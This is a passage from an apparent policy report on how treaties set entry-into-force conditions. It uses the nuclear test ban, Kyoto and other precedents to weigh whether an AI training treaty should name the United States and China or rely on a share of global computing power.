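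What a treaty required the named powers to give up may matter at least as much. The Outer Space Treaty mostly banned things they had not yet done. The test ban let them move their tests underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their weapons. The Washington treaty and START I required them to destroy weapons they already had, and took eighteen and forty months to enter into force. Two cases are weak evidence, and the collapse of the Soviet Union would have delayed START I under almost any entry-into-force clause. But an AI treaty that made American and Chinese companies stop their largest projects would resemble these two more than the faster agreements.

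### Easy treaties and hard ones

The table includes only treaties that took effect, so it cannot show how often named-state conditions succeed. It omits the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which still has not taken effect after thirty years, and the treaties that governments never finished writing because a great power had made clear that it would not join.

A complete list would have a further problem, because drafters choose the condition when they already have some idea of who will ratify. The test ban named the three powers that had just agreed on it and left out France and China, which did not want it. That earlier agreement largely explains why the clause was easy to satisfy.

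A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Twenty easy treaties each have a 90 per cent chance of taking effect, and twenty hard ones each have a 20 per cent chance. Drafters put named-state conditions in fifteen of the easy treaties and five of the hard ones. On average, 72.5 per cent of the treaties with such a condition would take effect, against 37.5 per cent of the others, so the condition would look effective even though it made no difference.

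Several of the real treaties were easy in this way. In 1963, the United Nations General Assembly unanimously called on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, more than three years before governments signed the Outer Space Treaty. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, well before the superpowers agreed on a draft convention. In both cases, the United States ratified a limit it had already accepted.

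The bias could also make the condition look worse than it is, because drafters may insist on the great powers mainly when the subject is dangerous and the powers distrust each other. A fair test would compare treaties of similar difficulty with and without named states, but difficulty is hard to judge before anyone knows the outcome.

Comparing dates within a single treaty avoids some of this trouble, because the subject and the governments stay the same. The deposit dates in the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) show that the agency had the eighteen ratifications it needed by 16 July 1957. Only the Soviet Union had ratified from the list of five, so the requirement for particular powers delayed the agency by thirteen days, until the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and France deposited their ratifications together on 29 July.

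Requiring the named powers to join delayed the Outer Space Treaty by about three months. If any five ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have taken effect by 12 July 1967 with Niger, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Finland, none of which had ever launched a satellite. That was a short delay for a treaty that bound both countries racing to the Moon, but those countries had already agreed on its terms.

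## Why has the nuclear test ban never entered into force?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996, but it cannot enter into force until all 44 listed states have ratified it. In late 2026, 35 had. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, according to the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty.

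Many states that are not on the list have also ratified the treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives totals of 179 ratifications and 188 signatures. The treaty still binds none of these states thirty years after it opened for signature.

### How the drafters arrived at 44

Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect 180 days after the last listed state deposits its ratification. The drafters also ruled out any date before 24 September 1998, to allow time to build a monitoring network and pass national laws. They evidently thought the treaty might be ready to take effect that soon.

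The list in Annex 2 had to satisfy two groups of governments, according to an analysis of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). One group insisted that it include the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and three states outside that treaty that had nuclear weapons or were close to having them (India, Israel and Pakistan). The other group would not accept a list that looked arbitrary or named only those eight.

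The drafters therefore used general criteria. A state is on the list if it meets all three:

- It belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996.
- It formally took part in the Conference's 1996 session.
- It appeared in one of two tables, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, of states with nuclear power reactors or research reactors.

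The drafters chose these neutral-looking criteria to produce the list of states they wanted. The Conference had admitted 23 new members, including Israel, on 17 June, so an earlier cutoff date would have left Israel out. The participation requirement excluded Yugoslavia, whose seat was empty because governments disagreed about which state had inherited it.

This approach gave a veto to 36 states besides the eight the drafters were targeting. In *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, Carlson (2019), a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbids 35 of the 44 to have nuclear weapons, so their ratifications add little. Egypt and Iran are among those 35, and neither has ratified. North Korea also went on the list because it had joined the Conference in the June enlargement and had a reactor. An AI treaty that used a general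 test, such as having large data centres, instead of naming two states could create unwanted vetoes in the same way.

### What each side wanted

The fullest account of the negotiation is Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009). Johnson reported on the talks from Geneva and later interviewed several of the chief negotiators. Johnson had earlier campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace and regards the entry-into-force condition as a serious mistake, so the book is more reliable on who proposed what than on why they proposed it.

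Most governments wanted a condition that would be easy to meet. Japan suggested 30 ratifications, and Australia and Indonesia suggested 60. They followed the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which required ratification by any 65 states. A Swedish draft required 40 ratifications, including those of the five recognised nuclear powers, and the United States also treated those five as the minimum.

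Britain, Russia, China and, at first, France wanted the list of states that had to ratify to include India, Israel and Pakistan too. Britain's ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring only a set number of ratifications offered "no guarantee of adherence by all—or indeed any" of the countries that mattered. Pakistan backed a strict condition to bind India, and Egypt did so to bind Israel.

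Several governments suggested ways to avoid a deadlock:

- The United States proposed letting the treaty start once 95 per cent of the listed states had ratified. Alternatively, if the five nuclear powers had all ratified, a conference could waive the missing ratifications after two years. Mexico called this "multi-hostage taking", because each of the five would still have a veto.
- Australia proposed that each ratifying state could waive the condition for itself, as a 1967 treaty on a Latin American nuclear-free zone allowed. Other governments replied that a test ban needed a shared monitoring network, which states acting one by one could not set up.
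- Austria proposed that the states that had ratified could agree to apply the treaty provisionally. The United States objected that an inspection would then depend on the cooperation of the state under suspicion.

In March 1996 Britain suggested a formula that would require ratification by only the five nuclear powers and India, Israel and Pakistan. The formula was open about which states it targeted, but few governments liked it. Japan and South Africa feared that it would give India, Israel and Pakistan a recognised nuclear status. Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, preferred to be on a list of more than forty states.

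The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, put a different list into his draft of 28 May. The draft required ratification by the 37 states that were to host a main seismic station or a radiation laboratory for the monitoring network. Ramaker later said he had meant the list as a placeholder, to make governments negotiate something better. But Russia said it was satisfied and treated the clause as final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it. India withdrew its monitoring stations from the network because they had put it on the list.

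Ramaker proposed a compromise on 20 June. If the required states had not all ratified within five years, the treaty would enter into force as long as 75 states had ratified. Any of those states could first call a conference, which would decide by a two-thirds majority, and a state that disagreed with the result could postpone its own membership. India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest, but Britain, China, Pakistan and Russia rejected it. Johnson thinks a version of this might have succeeded if Ramaker had put it in the May draft. The final text still required every listed state to ratify, and replaced the list of 37 states with one of 44.

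### Why India objected

India had called for an end to nuclear testing as early as 1954. In January 1996 it proposed that the treaty take effect only after all its parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. India argued that a ban without such a commitment would preserve the five nuclear powers' advantage, since they had already done the tests they needed.

India's distrust had grown in 1995, when governments extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Johnson writes in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* that India's political elite saw this as making the privileges of five states permanent. China carried out a nuclear test within days of the extension.

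India also objected to the entry-into-force clause. On 19 August, India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference that a few countries had rewritten the clause to impose obligations on India. She said it was unprecedented to deny a sovereign country its right of voluntary consent, according to the UN Information Service's *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996).

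This overstated the law. Annex 2 does not oblige India to ratify, and India has stayed out for thirty years. But the clause means that India's refusal keeps the treaty from entering into force for everyone else, which invites pressure on India. The American analyst George Perkovich had warned in early June that this would turn ratification into a "hot-button political issue" in India. He added that making the treaty depend on India was self-defeating if India was unlikely to sign anyway.

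India probably also refused because it wanted to test nuclear weapons. According to later reports that Johnson cites, a new prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, authorised nuclear tests in May 1996 but lost office after twelve days, before they could take place. India tested in May 1998, after Vajpayee had returned to power. A softer clause would have removed one of India's complaints but not its interest in testing.

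The Conference worked by consensus, so India could block the text there. Australia and 127 co-sponsors took it to the United Nations General Assembly instead, as SIPRI's *'Unfinished business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* recounts. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with Bhutan, India and Libya against, but India could still stop it from entering into force.

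### Did some supporters want delay?

A government that dislikes a treaty can support it in public while insisting on a condition it expects won't be met. Some negotiators suspected China of this, because its ambassador had said that China would stop testing once the treaty was in force, which left it free to continue for as long as ratification took. But China signed the treaty on the first day and announced no further tests after 1996.

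Russia may have been willing to accept a treaty without India, Israel and Pakistan, and its demand that they join may have been a bargaining position. A former US State Department official told Johnson that Russia sent Washington a memo at the height of the dispute. In it, Russia reportedly suggested that if the Conference failed to finish by September, the five nuclear powers should conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. But this account rests on one person's memory, and Russia's negotiator maintained that his country could not have compromised.

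Weston explained Britain's stance as a strategy for getting India to join. He said that a strict clause would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign, and that India would follow to escape isolation. Neither country signed. Johnson reports speculation that Britain's defence ministry was partly retaliating against the United States, but gives little evidence for it.

Britain's ratification in 1998 and Russia's in 2000 are weak evidence of good faith, because ratifying commits a state to little while other states are keeping the treaty from taking effect. The record fits hard bargaining and a bad forecast about India at least as well as it fits deliberate sabotage. Most governments wanted a flexible clause, but they made the mistake of organising late because they had not foreseen how much the issue would matter.

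### The nine hold-outs

The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators in favour, 51 against and one voting "present". Ratification needed 67 votes. Republican opponents argued that a ban would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he focused in the Senate on an arms treaty with Russia, and in 2010 the Republicans gained six Senate seats. The first Trump administration declined to resubmit the treaty. President Biden supported it but never pushed for a vote.

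China has waited for the United States to ratify first. It submitted the treaty to its legislature around 2000, and twelve years later the legislature had still not approved it. Johnson reports in *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force* that officials in Beijing said China would be ready to ratify as soon as American ratification was certain. They had considered ratifying first to help the treaty's American supporters, but decided against it because they expected the Americans to give nothing in return and believed Russia had lost leverage by ratifying early.

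Other countries were waiting too. Indian officials and scholars told Johnson in 2013 that there was no point in reopening India's debate until the United States and China had ratified. Pakistan had said that it would sign when India did, though some of the Indians doubted that it would. Israel, Egypt and Iran may each be basing their decision on what the other two do. North Korea has never signed and is the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons this century, most recently in September 2017.

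American ratification might therefore have brought in several other states, and the American refusal to ratify gave each of them a reason to wait. Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, though it remains a signatory. It could revoke its ratification because the treaty was not yet in force.

At the end of 2008, 148 states had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 whose ratification it requires had not. Indonesia later ratified, reducing that number to eight, and it returned to nine when Russia withdrew its ratification. Tonga became the latest state to ratify on 7 July 2026 (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026), but it is not one of the 44. The treaty gained 31 ratifications in almost eighteen years without coming any closer to entering into force.

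### What works anyway

The treaty required its monitoring system to be ready when the treaty took effect, so the signatories had reason to start building at once. In November 1996 they set up a Preparatory Commission, which had a budget of $132 million by 2018. Carlson reports that by March 2019 it had certified 297 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. The network detects vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and samples the air for radioactive material. It detected all six North Korean tests. It now has money problems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

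The nuclear powers have also mostly stopped testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, France and China in 1996, and India and Pakistan in 1998. These moratoria are national policies that a government can end without breaking the treaty's ban. They have lasted partly because the countries with the most testing experience no longer need to test. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2012 that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable without testing. A voluntary pause on building larger AI models would be harder to sustain, because developers still expect to learn a great deal from building them.

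### What has to wait

Although the ban is not in force, its signatories have an interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly stated that a nuclear test would defeat that purpose. Carlson doubts that this settles the matter for the United States, which has never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States also joined the statement under the Obama administration, and a later administration might not accept it.

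On-site inspections also have to wait until the treaty is in force. Any party will then be able to request one, and an Executive Council of member states will decide whether to approve it. Until then, the council does not exist and nobody can demand access to a test site.

In 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, China's former test site. The monitoring data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), because distant instruments may not be able to tell a very small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake. An inspection might have settled the question, but inspections can't take place until the treaty enters into force, and the United States and China are both among the states whose failure to ratify prevents that.

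The United States and China are both looking for substitutes. The United States has blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect muffled underground nuclear tests, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). The two countries are also discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

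In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary quickly denied any plans for explosive tests, and none had taken place by late September 2026. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, believes the White House is still exploring its options. An American test would probably lead other countries to test too, and experts quoted in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) think those tests would help these countries catch up with American knowledge.

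An AI treaty that had not entered into force would be harder to verify than the test ban. Stations in other countries can detect all but the smallest nuclear explosions, but a training run produces no seismic signal. Inspectors would have to visit data centres, and without a treaty in force they would need each government's permission.

### Ways around Annex 2

If the treaty had not entered into force three years after it opened for signature, a majority of the ratifying states could call a conference on how to speed up ratification. Such conferences have met every two years since 1999, most recently on 26 September 2025, and issue declarations urging the hold-outs to join. According to the article-by-article analysis from FAS, a conference cannot waive any of the 44 required ratifications.

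Carlson examined four ways to put the whole treaty into effect without the missing states.

Governments could adopt a new treaty. It could copy the existing text with an easier condition for entry into force, or it could be a short agreement declaring the test ban in force among the states that join. Copying the text could reopen old arguments about the rest of it. Either version might need fresh approval in every national legislature, and if some states that have ratified the current treaty stayed out, two groups of states would have different obligations.

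Governments cannot use the test ban's amendment procedure to change its entry-into-force condition because, as with other treaties, the procedure is not available until the treaty is in force. They avoided this problem with the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea by modifying its deep-seabed rules through a separate agreement before the convention took effect. They would need broad consent to do the same for the test ban.

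The ratifying states could waive the requirement that all 44 listed states ratify, by declaring in a protocol or a resolution that they no longer insist on it. Carlson thinks this is legally defensible because it would place no new duty on states outside the treaty. But the negotiators considered a waiver clause in 1996 and left it out, and a ratifying state that objected could reasonably argue that it had agreed to be bound only alongside the other 43.

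Provisionally applying the whole treaty could bring the Executive Council and inspections into operation before the treaty enters into force. The states that negotiated it would have to agree, perhaps through the General Assembly, and some governments have already opposed the idea.

Carlson believes all four options would need consensus among the ratifying states, because a split could damage the monitoring system that already works. Any one of those 179 states could therefore block an attempt to bypass the clause that gave 44 states a veto. Carlson also thinks it highly unlikely that the ratifying states would want to go ahead without the United States, given its importance to the treaty's purpose and funding, and concludes that none of the four options is realistic.

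Willing states could more easily take smaller steps, such as provisionally applying only the ban on testing or making their own legally binding promises not to test, but most of the states likely to do this have no nuclear weapons to test. The Security Council could in theory forbid all states from testing, but the United States and China could each veto that.

### Did the condition kill the treaty?

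Johnson and Carlson both blame the entry-into-force clause for the delay. Part of their argument is easy to check by comparing the ratifications to date with the other formulas governments proposed.

| Formula | Proposed by | Met by the ratifications so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 or any 60 states | Japan; Australia and Indonesia | Yes |
| 40 states, including the five nuclear powers | Sweden | No |
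| The five nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan | Britain | No |
| 95 per cent of listed states | United States | No: 42 of the 44 needed, and never more than 36 at once |
| A waiver conference, once the five nuclear powers had ratified | United States | No |
| Each ratifying state may waive the condition for itself | Australia | Yes, for states that chose to |
| A strict list for five years, then 75 states | Ramaker | Yes, unless a conference had voted against it |

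Any formula that required all five nuclear powers to ratify would have failed, because the United States and China have not ratified. The treaty would still not be in force if Annex 2 had named only those two countries, so the length of the list made less difference than it seems.

The comparison assumes that states would have behaved the same way under a different clause. Some might have been slower to ratify a ban that was about to bind them. Britain, China or Russia might have refused to sign, although the reported memo and China's concessions on other subjects suggest that at least two of them were more flexible than they claimed.

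An easier condition might also have put more pressure on the United States. When the Chemical Weapons Convention was about to take effect without it, the Clinton administration warned senators that Americans would be shut out of posts and decisions, and the United States ratified in April 1997. Johnson takes this as evidence that a flexible clause attracts great powers better than a strict one. Similar pressure might have changed some senators' votes on the test ban in 1999, but the treaty fell 19 votes short, and its opponents' main objections, which concerned the American arsenal and cheating, would have applied under any entry-into-force clause.

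An easier condition could have bound the states that were willing to join. Britain, France and Russia would have been under a legal ban for years, with a working council and inspections on their own territory. To leave, Russia would have had to withdraw from a treaty in force and declare that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, rather than revoke its ratification as it did in 2023. China's test site at Lop Nur would still have been closed to inspectors unless China had joined.

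## Which states should the condition cover, and could a share of computing power replace their names?

The drafters of the test ban treaty wanted eight particular states to join, but they ended up giving 44 a veto. To avoid a similar result, negotiators of an AI treaty would have to work out which states could defeat a cap on AI training by staying outside it. A state could do so by building the most advanced systems itself, hosting the computing power for someone else to build them, or supplying the chips.

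### Developers and computing power

The leading AI developers are nearly all American or Chinese. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. France has a serious developer in Mistral, but no company outside the United States and China is close to matching the leaders.

Computing power is also concentrated, but mostly in one country. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, counting the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have about 18 per cent. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new capacity reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has three of the 60 largest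 AI data centres, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

Chinese companies have about a tenth of the computing power of American companies but have stayed within seven months of them. A measure based on chips alone would therefore understate how important it is for China to join a treaty.

Other countries could become important quickly. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take twelve, according to Finke. But a newcomer would have to buy its chips from existing producers, who already can't meet demand. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint that takes years to relax. Whoever controls the chip supply can therefore decide, for some years at least, which outsiders become a threat.

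### The chip supply chain

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. American, Dutch and Chinese rules affect what companies along this chain can make and sell, as Kazamuki Markets' *How chip export controls travel through the semiconductor supply chain* (2026) explains.

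China depends on this chain and has some power over it. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. But China holds about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmakers need, according to Ruberry (2026), *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*.

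The treaty could also wait for the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Scher and colleagues leave room on their governing council for states with "specific leverage over AI development", and these three would be obvious candidates. But their absence would do damage more slowly than China's. If the Netherlands stayed out and sold chipmaking machines to a country outside the treaty, the buyer would still need years to turn them into a large supply of chips, whereas a Chinese company could begin a forbidden training run the next day if China stayed out.

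That difference is a good reason to leave the suppliers out of the entry-into-force condition. The parties would have time to bring them in later, and the suppliers could keep or tighten their own export controls without joining the treaty. Naming them would let any of three more parliaments block the treaty, and the parties could probably get the same protection another way.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is a harder case. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) reports that TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) finds that almost all the computing power behind leading AI models comes through that company. Taiwan's importance to the industry would put it on any list of required states. But Beijing regards it as part of China, most governments don't recognise it as a state, and it has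 had no seat at the United Nations since 1971. If the Secretary-General were the depositary, as in Miotti's draft, Taiwan could not deposit a ratification, so a clause requiring one could never be satisfied.

A widely used trade database lists Taiwan's exports under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified) instead of naming Taiwan, as World Trade Atlas notes. If the condition were based on shares of chip production, negotiators would still have to decide whether Taiwan's output counted as China's, as Taiwan's own or as nobody's. Washington and Taipei would refuse to count it as China's, and Beijing would refuse to count it as Taiwan's own.

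Governments have found ways to include Taiwan without calling it a state:

- It joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a category that the organisation's rules already allowed.
- It takes part in the commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific as a "fishing entity", under a separate instrument in which it agrees to be bound.
- It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, when many governments still recognised it as the government of China. After it lost its UN seat, the International Atomic Energy Agency kept inspecting its nuclear facilities under a 1971 agreement to which the United States is also a party.

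The nuclear arrangement is the most useful of these for an AI treaty, because it lets international inspectors into Taiwanese facilities without settling Taiwan's status. Chip inspectors could work under a similar agreement. American law already applies to much of TSMC's business, since its largest AI customers are American and US export rules cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. If the United States joined, it could apply many of the treaty's limits to Taiwanese production even before countries agreed on what to call Taiwan.

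Beijing might still object to a separate agreement, or refuse to ratify the treaty without a say in that agreement. Negotiators would do better to settle this before signature and keep Taiwan out of the entry-into-force clause.

### How Kyoto made Russia decisive

Drafters could avoid naming the United States and China by requiring that the ratifying states together hold a set share of the world's AI computing power. The best-known condition of this type is in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. According to United Nations records, at least 55 states had to ratify the protocol, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

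In May 2002, Iceland became the 55th state to ratify, according to the *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories*. The emissions requirement was harder to meet. The United States, with 36.1 per cent of the emissions counted, had withdrawn its support in 2001. The other industrialised countries had 63.9 per cent, 8.9 points more than the 55 per cent required, so any one of them with a share above 8.9 per cent could now block the protocol.

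Russia, with 17.4 per cent, was the only country above that line. Without Russia, the rest could have reached at most 46.5 per cent. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, fell just below the line, since its refusal would have left 55.4 per cent. The members of the European Union, which ratified together, had about 24 per cent and could have blocked the protocol as a group.

Australia, with 2.1 per cent, stayed out until 2007, which cut the margin from 8.9 points to 6.8 and lowered the share a country needed to block the protocol. Japan could then have blocked it, as could Germany, with 7.4 per cent, but both had ratified by June 2002. Under a share condition, each refusal reduces the margin and can give a veto to a country that didn't have one before.

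The Kyoto Protocol's entry-into-force condition did not name Russia. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* describes Russia's ratification as vital after the United States pulled out. Russia deposited it in November 2004, raising the ratifying countries' share of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions from 44.2 to 61.6 per cent. The protocol took effect on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it.

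### What Russia gained

Russia won an early concession on how much credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. Negotiators had agreed on limits for each country in July 2001, and Russia's was 17.6 million tonnes of carbon a year. At Marrakesh that November, Russia got it raised to 33 million. The United Nations history of the protocol describes the 39 decisions in the Marrakesh Accords as the rules that led states to ratify, so the other governments had a strong reason to give way.

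Russia gained a larger benefit in May 2004, when the European Union agreed terms for it to join the World Trade Organization. President Putin said then that the Union had met Russia halfway and that this would help the protocol. The Russian parliament approved the protocol that October.

Putin himself linked Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol to the European Union's support for its entry into the World Trade Organization, so the timing was probably not a coincidence. But the EU had its own commercial reasons for wanting Russia in the organization, and Russia still had to satisfy other members, which took until 2012. Russia also expected to benefit from the protocol itself. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and they had already fallen by about a third after the Soviet economy collapsed. Russia could therefore sell its unused allowance, although the American withdrawal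 had removed the largest likely buyer.

An AI treaty with a share condition could give some country the same opportunity. If the United States refused to join but the formula allowed the treaty to start without it, entry into force might then depend on the next-largest holder of computing power.

### Paris and the shipping treaties

The Paris Agreement of 2015 required 55 parties with 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to join before it took effect. China had about 20 per cent and the United States about 18, so even if both had refused, the other countries would have had 62 per cent. If Russia had refused as well, the three could have kept the agreement from taking effect.

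The Paris Agreement opened for signature on 22 April 2016 and took effect on 4 November, less than seven months later. The United States and China joined together in early September. The entry-into-force formula explains only part of this speed. The agreement also had two advantages: each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, and President Obama could join without asking the Senate. A binding cap on AI training would have neither.

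The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement stayed in force for its other parties both times.

Shipping treaties often require a share of the world's merchant fleet for entry into force. A 2004 convention on ballast water, which can carry species from one sea to another, needed 30 states with 35 per cent of world tonnage. It took effect in September 2017. Enough states had joined years earlier, but their share of a growing world fleet stayed just short of 35 per cent, and in late 2015 the International Maritime Organization had to recheck its tonnage data to see whether they had reached it. A 2009 convention on ship recycling needed 15 states with 40 per cent of tonnage and a minimum capacity for breaking up ships, and it took sixteen years to enter into force.

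Under a tonnage condition, a ship counts towards the state where its owner registers it, which is often not the owner's own state. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of world tonnage, mostly for foreign owners. Tonnage conditions therefore give great weight to three small states whose main connection with the ships is registration. A condition based on computing power could create a similar mismatch where data centres rent capacity to foreign companies.

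### A share condition for AI

The arithmetic is the same as for Kyoto. If a treaty requires a share of at least *T* per cent, a country with *s* per cent can block it alone when *T* is greater than 100 − *s*, because the other countries together fall short.

Suppose the United States has 75 per cent of AI computing power, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent. These figures are close to Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025, which put about three-quarters of the performance of AI computing clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Any threshold above 25 per cent makes the United States indispensable, and any above 85 per cent makes China indispensable too. At thresholds up to 90 per cent, the other countries together cannot block the treaty, because the two powers hold 90 per cent between them.

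A threshold of 88 per cent would therefore have the same effect as naming the United States and China in the clause. Both would have to join before the treaty could enter into force, and no other state would be needed.

Under the later estimate of 72 per cent for the United States, 10 for China and 18 for the other countries, the same clause would do almost the opposite of what its drafters intended. The United States and China together would have only 82 per cent, so they could no longer start the treaty, but the United States and the other countries would have 90 per cent and could start it without China.

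No other threshold solves this. China becomes indispensable only if the threshold is above 90 per cent, but any threshold above 82 per cent lets the other countries together block the treaty. A threshold can require both powers without letting the others block the treaty only if China has more computing power than all the countries outside the two powers combined. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will have around 15 per cent, Europe around 5 and the rest of the world around 11, which would leave China about one point behind the others' combined share.

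| Shares used | United States, China, others | United States can block above | China can block above | Others together can block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 75, 15, 10 | 25% | 85% | 90% |
| Epoch AI, added since 2022 | 72, 10, 18 | 28% | 90% | 82% |
| Europe 2031, forecast for 2031 | 69, 15, 16 | 31% | 85% | 84% |

Drafters could instead have the treaty take effect once no single state outside it has more than, say, 8 per cent of the world's AI computing power. On the later figures, both the United States and China would have to join. So would any other state that passed 8 per cent before the treaty took effect. Smaller countries could not combine to block the treaty, because the rule applies to each outsider separately. But China is only two percentage points above the limit, so the rule depends on measuring its share accurately, which nobody can do yet.

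### What exactly would the depositary count?

An American company might own chips in a Malaysian data centre and rent them to a Chinese developer. The treaty would have to specify whether those chips count for the United States, Malaysia or China.

China's share of computing power looks much smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. By this measure, China could block the treaty alone only if the threshold were at least about 95 per cent. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

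Location has the opposite weakness, because it can credit a country with machines that it hosts but doesn't run. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find similar gaps throughout the supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine positions in it, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern. They warn that neither a company's headquarters nor the place where it operates proves that a government controls the activity. Drafters would want to count the computing power that a government can restrict, but the data on this are worse than for the other measures.

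China's share of computing power also depends on the unit. 何 reports that China has about 18 per cent of AI chips by number but 10 per cent by computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. Europe 2031 puts its share at around 11 per cent by electric power. The treaty could therefore not enter into force without China if the required share were above about 82 per cent of chips, 90 per cent of computing power or 89 per cent of electric power. Computing speed also does not settle which chips are most useful. By one measure in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times.

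#### Hidden chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power there. The plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on indictments and journalists' reports about chips leaving the legal supply chain, and on evidence about dealers inside China. The main unknown is how much smuggling nobody has noticed.

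This uncertainty is large enough to affect whether a share condition is met. The report's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, out of a world total of about 22 million. Adding the smuggled chips brings its share to between about 7 and 13 per cent. If the treaty could not enter into force while any outsider had more than 8 per cent, the number of unrecorded chips could determine whether China had to join first.

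Customs records are of limited use for measuring a country's computing power. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* shows that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because data on the country's computing infrastructure are opaque. Counting only the largest sites would not be enough either, because the sixty or so that Liang describes account for only about 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

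Methods for measuring states' computing power may improve. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses ways to verify a chip's location, a leading proposal for enforcing export controls. A treaty would also need trustworthy meters on the chips themselves, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none yet meets the necessary standard. Inspectors could count chips more reliably once the treaty was in force, but a condition based on shares of computing power requires the count before then.

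#### Choosing a date

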